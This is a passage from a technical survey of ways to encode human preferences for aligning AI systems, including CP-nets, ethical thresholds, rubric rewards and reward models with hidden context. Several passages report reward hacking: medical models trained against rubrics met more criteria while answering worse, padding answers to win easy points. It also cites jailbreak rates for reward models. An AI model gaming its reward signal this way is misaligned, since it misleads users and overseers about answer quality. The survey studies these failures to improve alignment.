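Suppose a hospital agrees with the person about doses and length but wants a warning in every answer. Its net differs from the person's in one table entry. The two nets rank two pairs in opposite ways, and five other pairs are ranked by only one net. With a penalty of 0.5 for each of those five, the total is 4.5 out of 23 pairs, a distance of 0.20. A second hospital agrees with the person about length and warnings but prefers answers without a dose. Its net also differs in one entry, but the distance is 12 out of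 26, or 0.46.

With a first threshold of 0.3, the first hospital's chatbot would give the person their favorite answer, a short one with a dose and a warning, which is also the hospital's favorite. The second hospital's chatbot would look for a compromise. If its second threshold were strict, it would skip every answer with a dose and choose the short answer with neither a dose nor a warning.

Computing the exact distance means comparing all the outcomes, which soon becomes impractical. Loreggia and colleagues therefore propose two approximations that work directly from the tables. The first requires an order of the attributes in which every attribute comes after its parents in both nets. It uses this order to turn each net into a complete ranking, then calculates the share of outcome pairs that the two rankings order differently. With the order dose, warning, length, it gives 0.14 for the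 first hospital and 0.57 for the second, so it can underestimate or overestimate the exact distance. The second does not need a shared order.

They lacked real-world data, so they tested both approximations on randomly generated nets, 1,000 for each size from two to nine yes/no attributes. With nine attributes, the exact distance between two nets took about 32.9 seconds to compute, while either approximation took 27 milliseconds. They also used each approximation to judge which of two nets was closer to a third. The result differed from the one given by the exact distance in about 9% of cases for the approximation that needs a shared order, and in about 13% for the other. Both approximations did better than two simple measures that only compare table entries.

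Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMETRIC*, trained a neural network to estimate the distance instead, also on random nets. The network was faster and more accurate than the best earlier approximation. Such shortcuts are useful because the number of possible nets grows quickly, from 481,776 with four yes/no attributes to more than $5 \times 10^{40}$ with seven. If the system estimates the distance this way, though, people can still read both nets but can no longer see exactly why the system judged them too far apart.

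These experiments show that a program can compare nets quickly and fairly accurately, but they don't test the resulting decisions. A fuller version of *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports an experiment on the decision procedure, in which following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions as measured by the person's own preferences. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether people would consider the compromises ethical.

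A more basic problem is that the distance does not reflect the stakes, since it counts every pair of outcomes equally. Suppose two nets with ten yes/no attributes and no arrows disagree about one attribute. The exact distance between them is about 0.25 whether that attribute is the typeface or the presence of instructions for a lethal overdose. A first threshold of 0.3 would allow the person's choice in both cases. Greene and colleagues offer a way to avoid this by treating the most basic ethical rules as hard constraints that no preference can outweigh. In a CP-net, a developer could do this by fixing the required value before looking for the best outcome.

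Someone also has to decide what goes into the ethical net. Rossi and Mattei list this as an open problem and note that ethical principles differ between cultures and change over time. One option is to combine the nets of many people. Loreggia and colleagues study a procedure in which people vote on one attribute at a time, starting with the parent attributes, so that each vote can depend on the earlier results. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simple and efficient method comes within a factor of 4/3 of the best possible combined net, for a class that includes every net in which the arrows form a tree.

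### Duties that begin when another is broken

Ethical and legal rules often cover what to do after someone has broken a rule. A supplier must deliver on time, and if it delivers late, it must compensate the customer. An AI assistant should not delete files without permission, and if it does, it should tell the user. Philosophers call the second rule in each example a *contrary-to-duty obligation*.

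These obligations are a problem for standard deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. It defines an act as obligatory if it happens in every ideal world, where everyone does what they should. Nobody delivers late in such a world, so nobody owes compensation, and the logic can't represent the duty to pay. Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, argue that the solution is to rank the imperfect worlds as well.

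Their example is a town whose mayor forbids dogs. Anyone who has a dog anyway must have a fence, and anyone without a dog must not have one. In the CP-net, dog is the parent of fence, and the net gives this order:

$$\text{no dog, no fence} \succ \text{no dog, fence} \succ \text{dog, fence} \succ \text{dog, no fence}$$

The structure is the same as for doses and warnings. A resident who keeps a dog does better with a fence than without one, but even a needless fence with no dog ranks above a dog with a fence. This follows from the rule that the parent's preference takes priority, which may be too strict for some laws. Contract law, for example, might treat late delivery with generous compensation as no worse than some minor breaches.

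The example also covers permissions. The mayor says that residents may keep a cat or not, which Calegari and colleagues represent as indifference between the two. No rule mentions bobcats, so that attribute has no table, and the net doesn't rank any outcome that has a bobcat against one that doesn't. This separates what the rules explicitly allow from what they don't mention. Boutilier and colleagues show that indifference between two values of an attribute can make a CP-net inconsistent if another preference depends on that attribute. Nothing in the town's rules depends on cats, so the problem doesn't arise there.

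Calegari and colleagues use the same example to distinguish two reasons why a net may fail to compare outcomes. With the bobcats, the community has no recorded preference about the attribute. In other cases, it has preferences about every attribute but hasn't combined them, and Calegari and colleagues suggest adding a dependency to fix this. The six open pairs of painkiller answers are of this second kind, but adding a dependency would not help. The person prefers short answers whatever else they contain, so no true dependency is missing, but the net doesn't record how much content the person would give up for brevity.

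Calegari and colleagues described these results as preliminary. Two years later, *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) presented a version that uses generalized CP-nets, or GCP-nets. The tables in a GCP-net can be incomplete, which suits legal rules because few sets of rules cover every case.

### What statements offer and what they require

Supporters of CP-nets argue that people find conditional statements natural. Boutilier and colleagues point to an online shopping service that asked customers for ceteris paribus preferences, though without conditions, and to their own experience with web pages and medical records. These examples suggest that people can answer such questions, but they don't measure how accurate the answers are. Loreggia and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that qualitative preferences, which say what is better but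 not by how much, may reflect people's views more accurately than numbers do when information is uncertain.

Compactness is easier to establish, since it follows from the arithmetic, though one yes/no attribute with nine yes/no parents already needs 512 rows.

The strongest reason for using CP-nets to align AI may be that people can inspect them. A pharmacist can read the rule that an answer without a dose should have no warning, disagree with it and change it. The change directly reverses two swaps, one between short answers and one between long ones, and a program can list any other pairs it affects. By contrast, researchers had to run experiments to find the length biases in reward models.

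The main objection is that someone has to name the attributes first, and people cannot always do so, as the goldfish poems illustrated. Leaving an attribute out can also be dangerous. The painkiller net has an attribute for whether an answer gives a dose but none for whether the dose is correct, so it ranks a short answer with a warning and a fatal dose as one of the best possible answers. A person comparing two answers might notice the error without anyone having listed accuracy as an attribute, but only if they knew the right dose.

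A named attribute is useful only if the machine can recognize it. Greene and colleagues raised this problem for rules such as "don't lie", which require a machine to understand which statements would be lies in a given situation. That seemed to them to need something like general intelligence. LLMs have since weakened the objection, because developers now routinely use them to judge whether an answer meets a written criterion. But a net that relies on an LLM judge is only partly inspectable, because people can read in its table what should happen when an answer contains a lie but can't see how the LLM's neural network identifies one.

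Greene and colleagues also warn that a strict rule can produce an unacceptable result or fail to cover a situation its writers did not foresee. They cite Aristotle's view that a good judge needs *equity*, the ability to correct or supplement the law in such cases. A CP-net shows some of these gaps, as with the bobcats and the six open pairs, but it does not show when a rule is wrong for a case it covers, such as that of the user who found the last answer too brief.

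Some researchers extend the structure. SEP-nets, for example, add a person's evaluation of the scenario to CP-nets. Rossi and Mattei also describe learning ethical limits from examples instead of rules. A parent might mark some films as suitable for a child and others as unsuitable, and a recommender system would learn from these labels while learning what the child enjoys. A setting controls how much weight each gets. The parent doesn't have to say what makes a film unsuitable, but can no longer read the limit as a rule. Rossi and Mattei would like developers to be able to combine rules and learning, using one for the ethical limits and the other for the goal. They leave open how to measure the distance between a set of rules and a learned model.

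## The case for comparisons with structure built into the model

A developer can ask people only for comparisons and still decide in advance what form the learned preferences will take. For example, the model might have a separate rule for each attribute, or require a description of the user before it can score an answer. Judging stays as easy as before, and people can read at least part of the result. In most of this work, however, an LLM or the researchers, rather than the people making the comparisons, choose the structure.

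### Naming the context before judging the pair

Human annotators sometimes agree on as few as 65% of comparisons. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, attribute part of this disagreement to missing context. They use a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment *basic* if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances and *non-basic* otherwise. "The warning improves this answer" is non-basic, since it may be true for a lay reader and false for a clinician. Annotators who see only the question have to guess who asked it, and a reward model trained on their choices learns those guesses. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if two groups of users want opposite answers, a single shared reward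 gives both answers about the same score and satisfies neither group.

Pitis and colleagues propose a system that first identifies a context, such as "the reader is a clinician", and then compares the answers in that context. This resembles a conditional preference in which the "if" part is a sentence and the "then" part is an ordinary comparison, so nobody has to list the answer's attributes.

They also show how errors in the two steps add up. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two answers for a user in context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the reward model's estimate of it. If the system infers the context $\hat c$, it will use the estimate $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$. Adding and subtracting $\hat\Delta_c$ gives

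$$\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c} = (\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c) + (\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}).$$

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; \underbrace{|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c|}_{\text{prediction error}} + \underbrace{|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|}_{\text{cost of the wrong context}}.$$

The prediction error is how far off the reward model would be if it were given the true context. The other term measures how much the model's estimate changes because the system inferred a different context.

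Suppose two answers both give the dose, but only the first includes a warning. The first is better by 2 points for a lay reader and worse by 1 for a clinician. The reward model estimates these differences as +1.5 and −0.5. If a clinician asks the question and the system takes them for a lay reader, it estimates +1.5 when the truth is −1, an error of 2.5. Prediction error accounts for 0.5 of this, and the wrong context for the other 2. Asking "Are you a clinician?" would cut the error to 0.5 and put the right answer first. The same mistake might do little or no harm if only one answer gave the dose, because both readers want it.

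A reward model may show little added error when given the wrong context because it ignores context altogether. Such a model would estimate +1.5 for both readers, so mistaking one for the other would add no error, but its estimate for the clinician would still be off by 2.5. Pitis and colleagues found that existing models sometimes ignore the context, and they trained a new one on pairs in which a change of context reverses the preference.

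Often a system can only estimate how likely each context is. Pitis and colleagues define an answer's value as its average over the possible contexts, although standard RLHF does not combine preferences in this way. If $p_z$ is the true probability of context $z$ and $\hat p_z$ the estimated one, the error is at most

$$\sum_z p_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| + \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z - \hat p_z|.$$

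Suppose 90% of the people who ask about the painkiller are lay readers and the system assumes 70%. Even if it knows the true differences, +2 and −1, it will put the average benefit of the warning at 1.1 points instead of 1.7.

These bounds show where errors come from, but they don't guarantee that either part will be small. The size of each part depends on how much the context includes. With no context, all the error is prediction error. If the context were "the preferred answer is the first one", prediction would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. They also suspect that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than possible answers. If so, developers might do better to pay annotators to describe the context than to rank answers to ambiguous questions.

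### A rule for each attribute

Context can also change how important a single attribute is. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should keep away from a hot stove but can pass over a cold one. The person cares about safety in both cases, and only the importance of distance from the stove changes.

Their method uses two kinds of comparison. To teach the robot about one feature, such as distance from the stove, the person looks at two situations and says in which one the robot respects that feature better, or that they are equal. From these answers the robot learns that every distance is equally good when the stove is off. The person then compares whole situations, which teaches the robot how to trade features off against each other. This approach fits a clinician who no longer cares about warnings. It fits less well when a warning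 helps beside a dose but distracts without one, because the preference itself reverses.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, developed a model that can represent such reversals. They study how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, and they model the decision in two stages. In the first, an *editing rule* turns the value of each attribute into points. Someone might ignore a patient's criminal record, or care whether the patient has any dependents but not how many. The rule for one attribute can also depend on the values of others, which Cousins and colleagues call condition features. In the second stage, the person adds up the points and compares the totals. The probability of choosing option $x$ over option $x'$ is

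$$P(x \succ x') = \sigma\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i;\, x_\omega) - \sum_i h_i(x'_i;\, x'_\omega)\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is the value of attribute $i$, $h_i$ is its editing rule, and $x_\omega$ stands for the values of the condition features. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve. If it is the logistic function, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a score made up of separate, readable parts.

The painkiller score with 4 points for a dose, 2 for a warning that fits it and 1 for being short already has this form, with the dose as the condition feature. The editing rule gives 2 points for including a warning when there is a dose and 2 points for leaving it out when there isn't. The opposite choice gets 0 in each case. These are the two warning rows of the CP-net with points attached, and the points also rank the six pairs that the net left open. For example, a long answer with a dose and a warning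 scores 3 points more than a short one with neither, so the model predicts that the person will choose the long answer about 95% of the time.

Cousins and colleagues justify the formula with axioms about choice probabilities:

- *Complementarity*: the order in which the person sees two options makes no difference.
- *Weak transitivity*: the probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
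- *Codomain span*: for any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another option that the person would reject in favor of the first with exactly that probability.
- *Noninteractive compositionality*: the effect of changing two attributes together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
- *Conditionally interactive compositionality*: the same is true, but only if neither of the two is a condition feature.

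Weak transitivity and codomain span, with a continuity assumption, are enough to give each option a single score. Noninteractive compositionality then splits the score into one independent rule per attribute. Using conditional compositionality instead lets the rules depend on condition features, and conditional preferences enter the model only through this change.

The painkiller answers show why the replacement is necessary. A long answer with neither a dose nor a warning scores 2. Adding only the dose raises the score by 2, and adding only the warning lowers it by 2. Under noninteractive compositionality these effects cancel, so the model would predict an even chance that the person prefers an answer with both to one with neither. But the answer with both scores 6, so the probability is about 98%. The conditional version avoids this mistake because the axiom doesn't apply to changes in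 condition features, such as the dose.

Cousins and colleagues say that the axioms describe an ideal chooser, free of cognitive biases, and that real people's choices can violate transitivity and depend on the order of the options. Codomain span also requires a continuous range of options, which eight painkiller answers cannot provide. When every attribute is yes/no, the axioms therefore do not prove the formula, though it may fit well as an assumption.

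More condition features mean more rules to learn, so Cousins and colleagues used only one in their tests on real decisions. In those tests, the model predicted choices about as well as the best alternatives. For one participant, it inferred that extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The researchers also assumed that each attribute always affects the choice in the same direction. This is reasonable for years of life, but a model of the painkiller answers would have to drop the assumption, since a warning can count for or against an answer.

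### Scoring answers on named criteria

Kidney patients in these studies come with a short list of attributes, while a chatbot's answer is just text. An LLM can supply the missing values. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had one rate each answer on 13 features, including factuality, readability and whether the answer was too long. They then used human comparisons to fit one weight $\lambda_k$ to each feature:

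$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)\big)\Big),$$

where $r_k(x,A)$ is the rating of answer $A$ on feature $k$. They argue that a model with so few weights has little room to learn accidental patterns in the data, and in their tests it was harder to exploit than a standard reward model. Somebody still has to choose the features, though *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a way to find them automatically.

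Rubrics usually contain more specific criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an LLM write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, with a good reference answer as a guide. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a common pitfall earns 0.9. An LLM judge then checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

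$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not. Unlike RUBRIC-ARROW, this procedure needs no comparisons.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric partly by its division into mutually independent criteria. In the medicine example, the warning and the dose are not independent. Suppose a rubric treats the dose as essential (weight 1), a warning as important (0.7) and brevity as optional (0.3). A short answer with a warning but no dose earns (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.50, while a short answer with neither earns only 0.3/2 = 0.15, yet the person in the example prefers the answer with neither. Changing the warning's weight cannot fix this, because a positive weight raises the score of answers that give a warning without a dose, and a negative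 weight lowers the score of answers that give both.

The developer can fix this with a condition, replacing "has a warning" with "has a warning if it gives the dose, and no warning if it does not" and keeping the weight at 0.7. The table compares this version with the original rubric and with two other ways of connecting the criteria. Its rows follow the person's own ranking, best first. A long answer would score 0.15 less in every case.

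| Short answer with | Independent criteria | Warning must fit the dose | Warning counts only beside a dose | Dose and warning count only together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dose and warning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| dose alone | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| neither | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| warning alone | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Only the rubric in which the warning must fit the dose reproduces the whole ranking.

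Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, connect criteria with a graph, which makes their method the closest relative of a CP-net among rubrics. In one of their examples, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply mainly when the answer gives clinical advice. An arrow runs from the condition to the criterion that depends on it. If the judge gives criterion $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being true, the method adjusts it to

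$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

where the product covers the parents of $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that remains if parent $j$ fails. A value of 0 makes the parent a strict condition, while Lv and colleagues use 0.2 and 0.6 for strong and weak prerequisites. If the judge is 90% sure that an answer has a warning but only 50% sure that it gives a dose, a strict condition reduces the credit for the warning from 0.9 to 0.45.

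These arrows can reduce the effect of a criterion but cannot reverse it. If a warning counts only when a dose is present, "neither" and "warning alone" tie in the table. A developer who wanted the full conditional preference could add a penalty for warnings that applies only when the dose is missing.

Conditions can also come from the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) considered fixed weights too rigid, since safety matters more for a dangerous request than for a mathematics problem. They trained a reward model to rate answers on 19 objectives, then used comparisons to train a small network that reads the prompt and sets the weights. Such a network could give warnings less weight when a clinician asks, but it couldn't adjust that weight based on whether the answer gives a dose, because it doesn't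 read the answer.

### When the structure is wrong

In a weighted sum, several minor successes can make up for a serious failure. The effect grows when developers train an LLM against the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes medical models that met more criteria after training but did worse on separate criteria written by physicians. In response to "My baby has a fever", one model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The proposed explanation is that each criterion adds a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet, and a reminder to drink water is easier to produce than a correct decision about urgency.

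That study's remedy was to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in the group. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss, which is good evidence that adding up separate scores was part of the problem. But grouping can also be wrong. If the dose and the warning earn credit only together, an answer with the dose alone scores no better than one with neither, which contradicts the person's first rule.

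Adding the wrong connections can be worse than adding none. When Lv and colleagues rearranged their arrows at random, the trained model scored slightly lower than with independent criteria. It also scored lower when they kept the right arrows but made every condition all-or-nothing, probably because the judge's mistakes then wiped out credit that the answer deserved. People who checked a sample of the arrows found 91.7% of them valid, but they did not check for missing arrows.

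*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that, with the criteria and the judge's verdicts held fixed, changing the weights or arranging the criteria in a hierarchy made little difference to accuracy. That study used rubrics only to evaluate answers, whereas the medical models were trained against their rubrics and had many chances to learn easy ways to gain points. How the criteria are combined may therefore matter more in training than in evaluation.

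Developers can avoid choosing a formula by letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also prefers this approach, because scoring medical criteria separately led to answers about twice as long. The drawback is that people can read the criteria but can't see how the LLM judge combines them.

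Criteria with equal written weights can also have unequal effects, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), because a judge separates good from bad answers more sharply on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first has four times the influence.

Supporters of plain comparisons can again object that any list of criteria leaves something out. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true reward that the set completely fails to capture. The proof doesn't show that people's actual preferences are of this kind. Still, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in practice, a stronger judge did not prevent overall quality from declining when the rubric left out important kinds of error.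 The objection applies less to context-aware reward models, since they still judge the whole answer.

### Rules that people never stated

Supporters of stated preferences can object that these methods produce rules without asking anyone for them. Cousins and colleagues infer each person's editing rules from their choices. Go and colleagues picked the features themselves, and Gunjal and colleagues had an LLM write the criteria. Pitis and colleagues added context to real comparisons from Arena by having GPT-4 guess it, in one version after seeing which answer the person had chosen. An explanation that an LLM constructs afterward may fit the person's choice without being their reason for it.

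Inferred rules can be good. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, rubrics written by an LLM given a reference answer worked about as well as rubrics written by human experts. But good average results do not show that a model has found the right condition. Suppose that in all of a person's comparisons, the answers with a dose are short and the answers without one are long. "I want a warning if the answer gives the dose" and "I want a warning if the answer is short" then predict every choice equally well. As with length and quality, more comparisons of the same kind would not show which rule is right, though the two rules would lead to different predictions for a long answer that gave a dose.

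The person could settle the matter in one sentence if asked. Asking is easier with a structured model than with an ordinary reward model, because there is a definite rule to show the person. Cousins and colleagues suggest that users could replace a learned rule when it reflects a bias or a shortcut they would not endorse, but the researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the rules the model infers for them.

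## What each approach can and cannot express

A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it may seem unable to hold a conditional preference like the one about warnings. That is true only if the number is a sum of separate scores for each attribute. Suppose an answer earns $a$ points for its value on the dose and $b$ points for its value on the warning. The person wants a warning when the answer gives the dose, so

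$$a(\text{dose}) + b(\text{warning}) > a(\text{dose}) + b(\text{no warning}).$$

They want no warning when the dose is missing, so

$$a(\text{no dose}) + b(\text{no warning}) > a(\text{no dose}) + b(\text{warning}).$$

The points for the dose cancel in both lines, so the first requires $b(\text{warning}) > b(\text{no warning})$ and the second requires the opposite. No choice of points satisfies both, however many comparisons a developer collects. Points for length would cancel in the same way.

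Scoring the dose and the warning together solves the problem. An answer can earn 4 points for both, 3 for the dose alone, 2 for neither and 1 for the warning alone. Each answer still gets a single score, and the scores satisfy both rules.

The same is possible for any consistent CP-net, including every acyclic one. Take a ranking of the outcomes that satisfies the net, and number them from worst to best. The numbers form a utility function that obeys every rule, so a single score can represent conditional preferences. It fails to do so when the reward has the wrong form, as in a rubric with independent criteria, or when the data never show what people want if the dose is missing.

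### Six pairs that a score has to decide

A score also ranks pairs that the person's rules leave undecided, such as the six open pairs in the painkiller net. Suppose each answer gets the 4, 3, 2 or 1 points for its content, plus a bonus if it is short. The table shows which answer in each pair scores higher when the bonus is 0.5 and when it is 1.5.

| Long answer with | Short answer with | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1.5 |
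|---|---|---|---|
| dose and warning | dose alone | long | short |
| dose and warning | neither | long | long |
| dose and warning | warning alone | long | long |
| dose alone | neither | long | short |
| dose alone | warning alone | long | long |
| neither | warning alone | long | short |

Both scores obey all four of the person's rules. A developer could produce any of the 14 rankings that satisfy the net by also changing the content points. A reward model's scores always produce one of these rankings or a tie, even if no comparison in its data bears on the choice. A tie is also a claim about people's preferences, because equal scores predict that people will choose each answer half the time.

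A CP-net has the opposite limit, since it cannot record these trade-offs even when the person knows them. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) gives a small example with two yes/no attributes. Someone prefers "yes" on both, but would rather have only the first than only the second. Ordinary ceteris paribus rules about one attribute at a time cannot express that last preference directly, and any set of them that implies it also places another outcome between the two.

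### Adding importance or numbers

One remedy is to let people say which attributes matter more. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2011) describes trade-off-enhanced CP-nets (TCP-nets), which add two kinds of connection. An importance arrow means one attribute always matters more than another. A conditional importance link has a table that shows how the order of importance depends on other attributes.

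In the medicine example, the person might say that the dose matters more than length. A long answer with the dose is then preferred to a short one without it, provided both include the warning or both omit it. This settles two of the six pairs directly, and two more follow by chaining preferences. Adding that the warning matters more than length settles the rest, all in favor of content, as with the bonus of 0.5.

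The ranking with a bonus of 1.5 is harder to express. Length matters more than the dose if there is no warning, but less if there is one. A conditional importance table can record this, and another statement can make length more important than the warning. Two pairs of answers that differ in all three attributes remain unranked, because importance statements compare only two attributes with each other.

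Conditional preference theories allow statements about several attributes at once. Fargier and Mengin illustrate them with a holiday. The traveler prefers city 3 to city 1 and, if leaving now, prefers flying to driving. These rules don't settle whether to fly to city 1 or drive to city 3, so the traveler adds that flying to city 1 is better. The traveler can also say that leaving now is better whatever the city and the means of travel, which makes the date more important than both. A person can express any ordering with such statements, if necessary by listing it pair by pair.

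A *lexicographic preference tree* instead ranks the attributes by importance, and the ranking can differ between branches. To compare two answers, a program goes down the tree from the top to the first attribute on which they differ. With dose first, warning second and length third, the painkiller tree gives the same ranking as the bonus of 0.5. But no tree with one attribute at each node can give the ranking for the bonus of 1.5, because doing better on lower attributes cannot make up for doing worse on a higher one.

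Numbers avoid this restriction. A *GAI-net* (for generalized additive independence) adds up scores for small groups of attributes, which may overlap. One example is the sum of the 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for dose and warning and the bonus for length. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) combines these sums with the arrows of a CP-net, so the numbers also satisfy ceteris paribus rules. The person has to supply trade-off weights, but a program can still find the best outcome efficiently and compare two outcomes by adding up their scores.

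Not every reasonable GAI-net is also a UCP-net. The first score in the medicine example gave 4 points for a dose and 2 for a warning that fits it. If the dose earns only 1 point, the order becomes:

$$\text{dose and warning} \succ \text{neither} \succ \text{dose alone} \succ \text{warning alone}$$

This order would suit someone who thinks a dose without a warning is dangerous. The dose is no longer always better, all else being equal, so the arrow from dose to warning is wrong. Fargier and Mengin show that statements about one attribute at a time cannot capture this order, even with importance added. A CP-net would need arrows in both directions between dose and warning, and would still leave some pairs open. This seems to be a reasonable preference that needs a cycle, though the researchers who developed CP-nets found such preferences hard to think of.

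More expressive statements also make reasoning harder. In the table, "NP-hard" means no known method stays fast on the hardest cases as the number of attributes grows. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder still.

| Structure | Ranking with a bonus of 1.5 | Comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic CP-net | six pairs open | NP-hard, but fast if the arrows form a tree |
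| TCP-net | two pairs open | at least as hard as for CP-nets |
| Conditional preference theory | complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Lexicographic tree, one attribute per node | impossible | fast |
| UCP-net | complete | fast |

These are worst cases, and a net with three attributes is easy to reason about in any of these forms.

### Turning statements into a utility function

Every consistent set of statements fits some utility function, so a program can look for one. McGeachie's thesis, *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2002), gives an algorithm for doing this with yes/no attributes. The algorithm builds a graph with a node for each outcome and an arrow wherever a rule ranks one outcome above another. It then assigns each outcome a number so that the higher-ranked outcome in each linked pair gets the larger number. The program can then compare any two outcomes by their numbers.

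Different ways of assigning the numbers can order the open pairs differently. One way is to give each outcome the length of the longest chain of arrows leading down from it. The short painkiller answer with a dose and a warning gets 4, and the long one with only a warning gets 0. This is equivalent to a brevity bonus of exactly 1, so three of the six open pairs become ties. For example, the method creates a tie between a long answer with a dose and a warning and a short one with the dose alone, although the person never said they were indifferent between them.

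The graph also doubles in size with each attribute, so the method can take exponential time. McGeachie reduces the work by splitting the attributes into independent groups, building a small utility function for each and choosing weights for their sum. In the painkiller example, dose and warning would form one group and length the other. The combined function would be fast to use, but the weight on length would still be partly arbitrary unless the person supplied a trade-off between the groups.

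### When the data leave out the condition

A reward model can only condition on its input. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything outside that input that affects people's judgments, including who the judge is and which instructions they followed. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible score and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

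Suppose 60% of judges are clinicians and 40% are lay readers, and the model's data doesn't identify which are which. Clinicians rank the dose alone first, then the dose with a warning, then neither. Lay readers think a dose without a warning is dangerous, so they rank the dose with a warning first, neither second, and the dose alone last.

| Answer | Against dose and warning | Against dose alone | Against neither | Average |
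|---|---|---|---|---|
| dose and warning | | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| dose alone | 60% | | 60% | 60% |
| neither | 0% | 40% | | 20% |

The dose alone beats each of the other answers by a majority, but the dose with a warning has the higher average and gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of judges will choose the dose with a warning over the dose alone, but only 40% do. The third answer reverses the order of the other two even though nobody ranks it first. Without it, the dose alone would score higher.

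That result might be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks the dose with a warning last. But Borda counting can harm a minority, because comparisons don't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Poorer students lose a lot from this, for a small gain to the majority. No method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. The Bradley-Terry model does rank answers by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. But ranking by average utility can let a few people with extreme preferences decide the result.

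Borda counting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the clinicians falsely ranked the dose with a warning last, its average would fall to 40% and the dose alone would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a partial remedy on data in which some judges had rated helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. They then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of that range. This cut the rate to 13.4% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method can detect disagreement among judges without information about its cause, but it cannot identify which answer suits a particular user.

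Pooled comparisons can also hide how opinion is divided. If half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, even though B is nobody's favorite in the first case and A is nobody's favorite in the second. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that no method can recover the true shares of opinion when different populations produce identical comparisons. They can still work out which shares are possible, and they propose choosing answers roughly in proportion to those shares.

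*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no set of scores fits, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The developer's choice of pairs therefore affects the ranking. If the data contained ten times as many comparisons between the top two painkiller answers as between either of them and the third, the dose alone would rank first.

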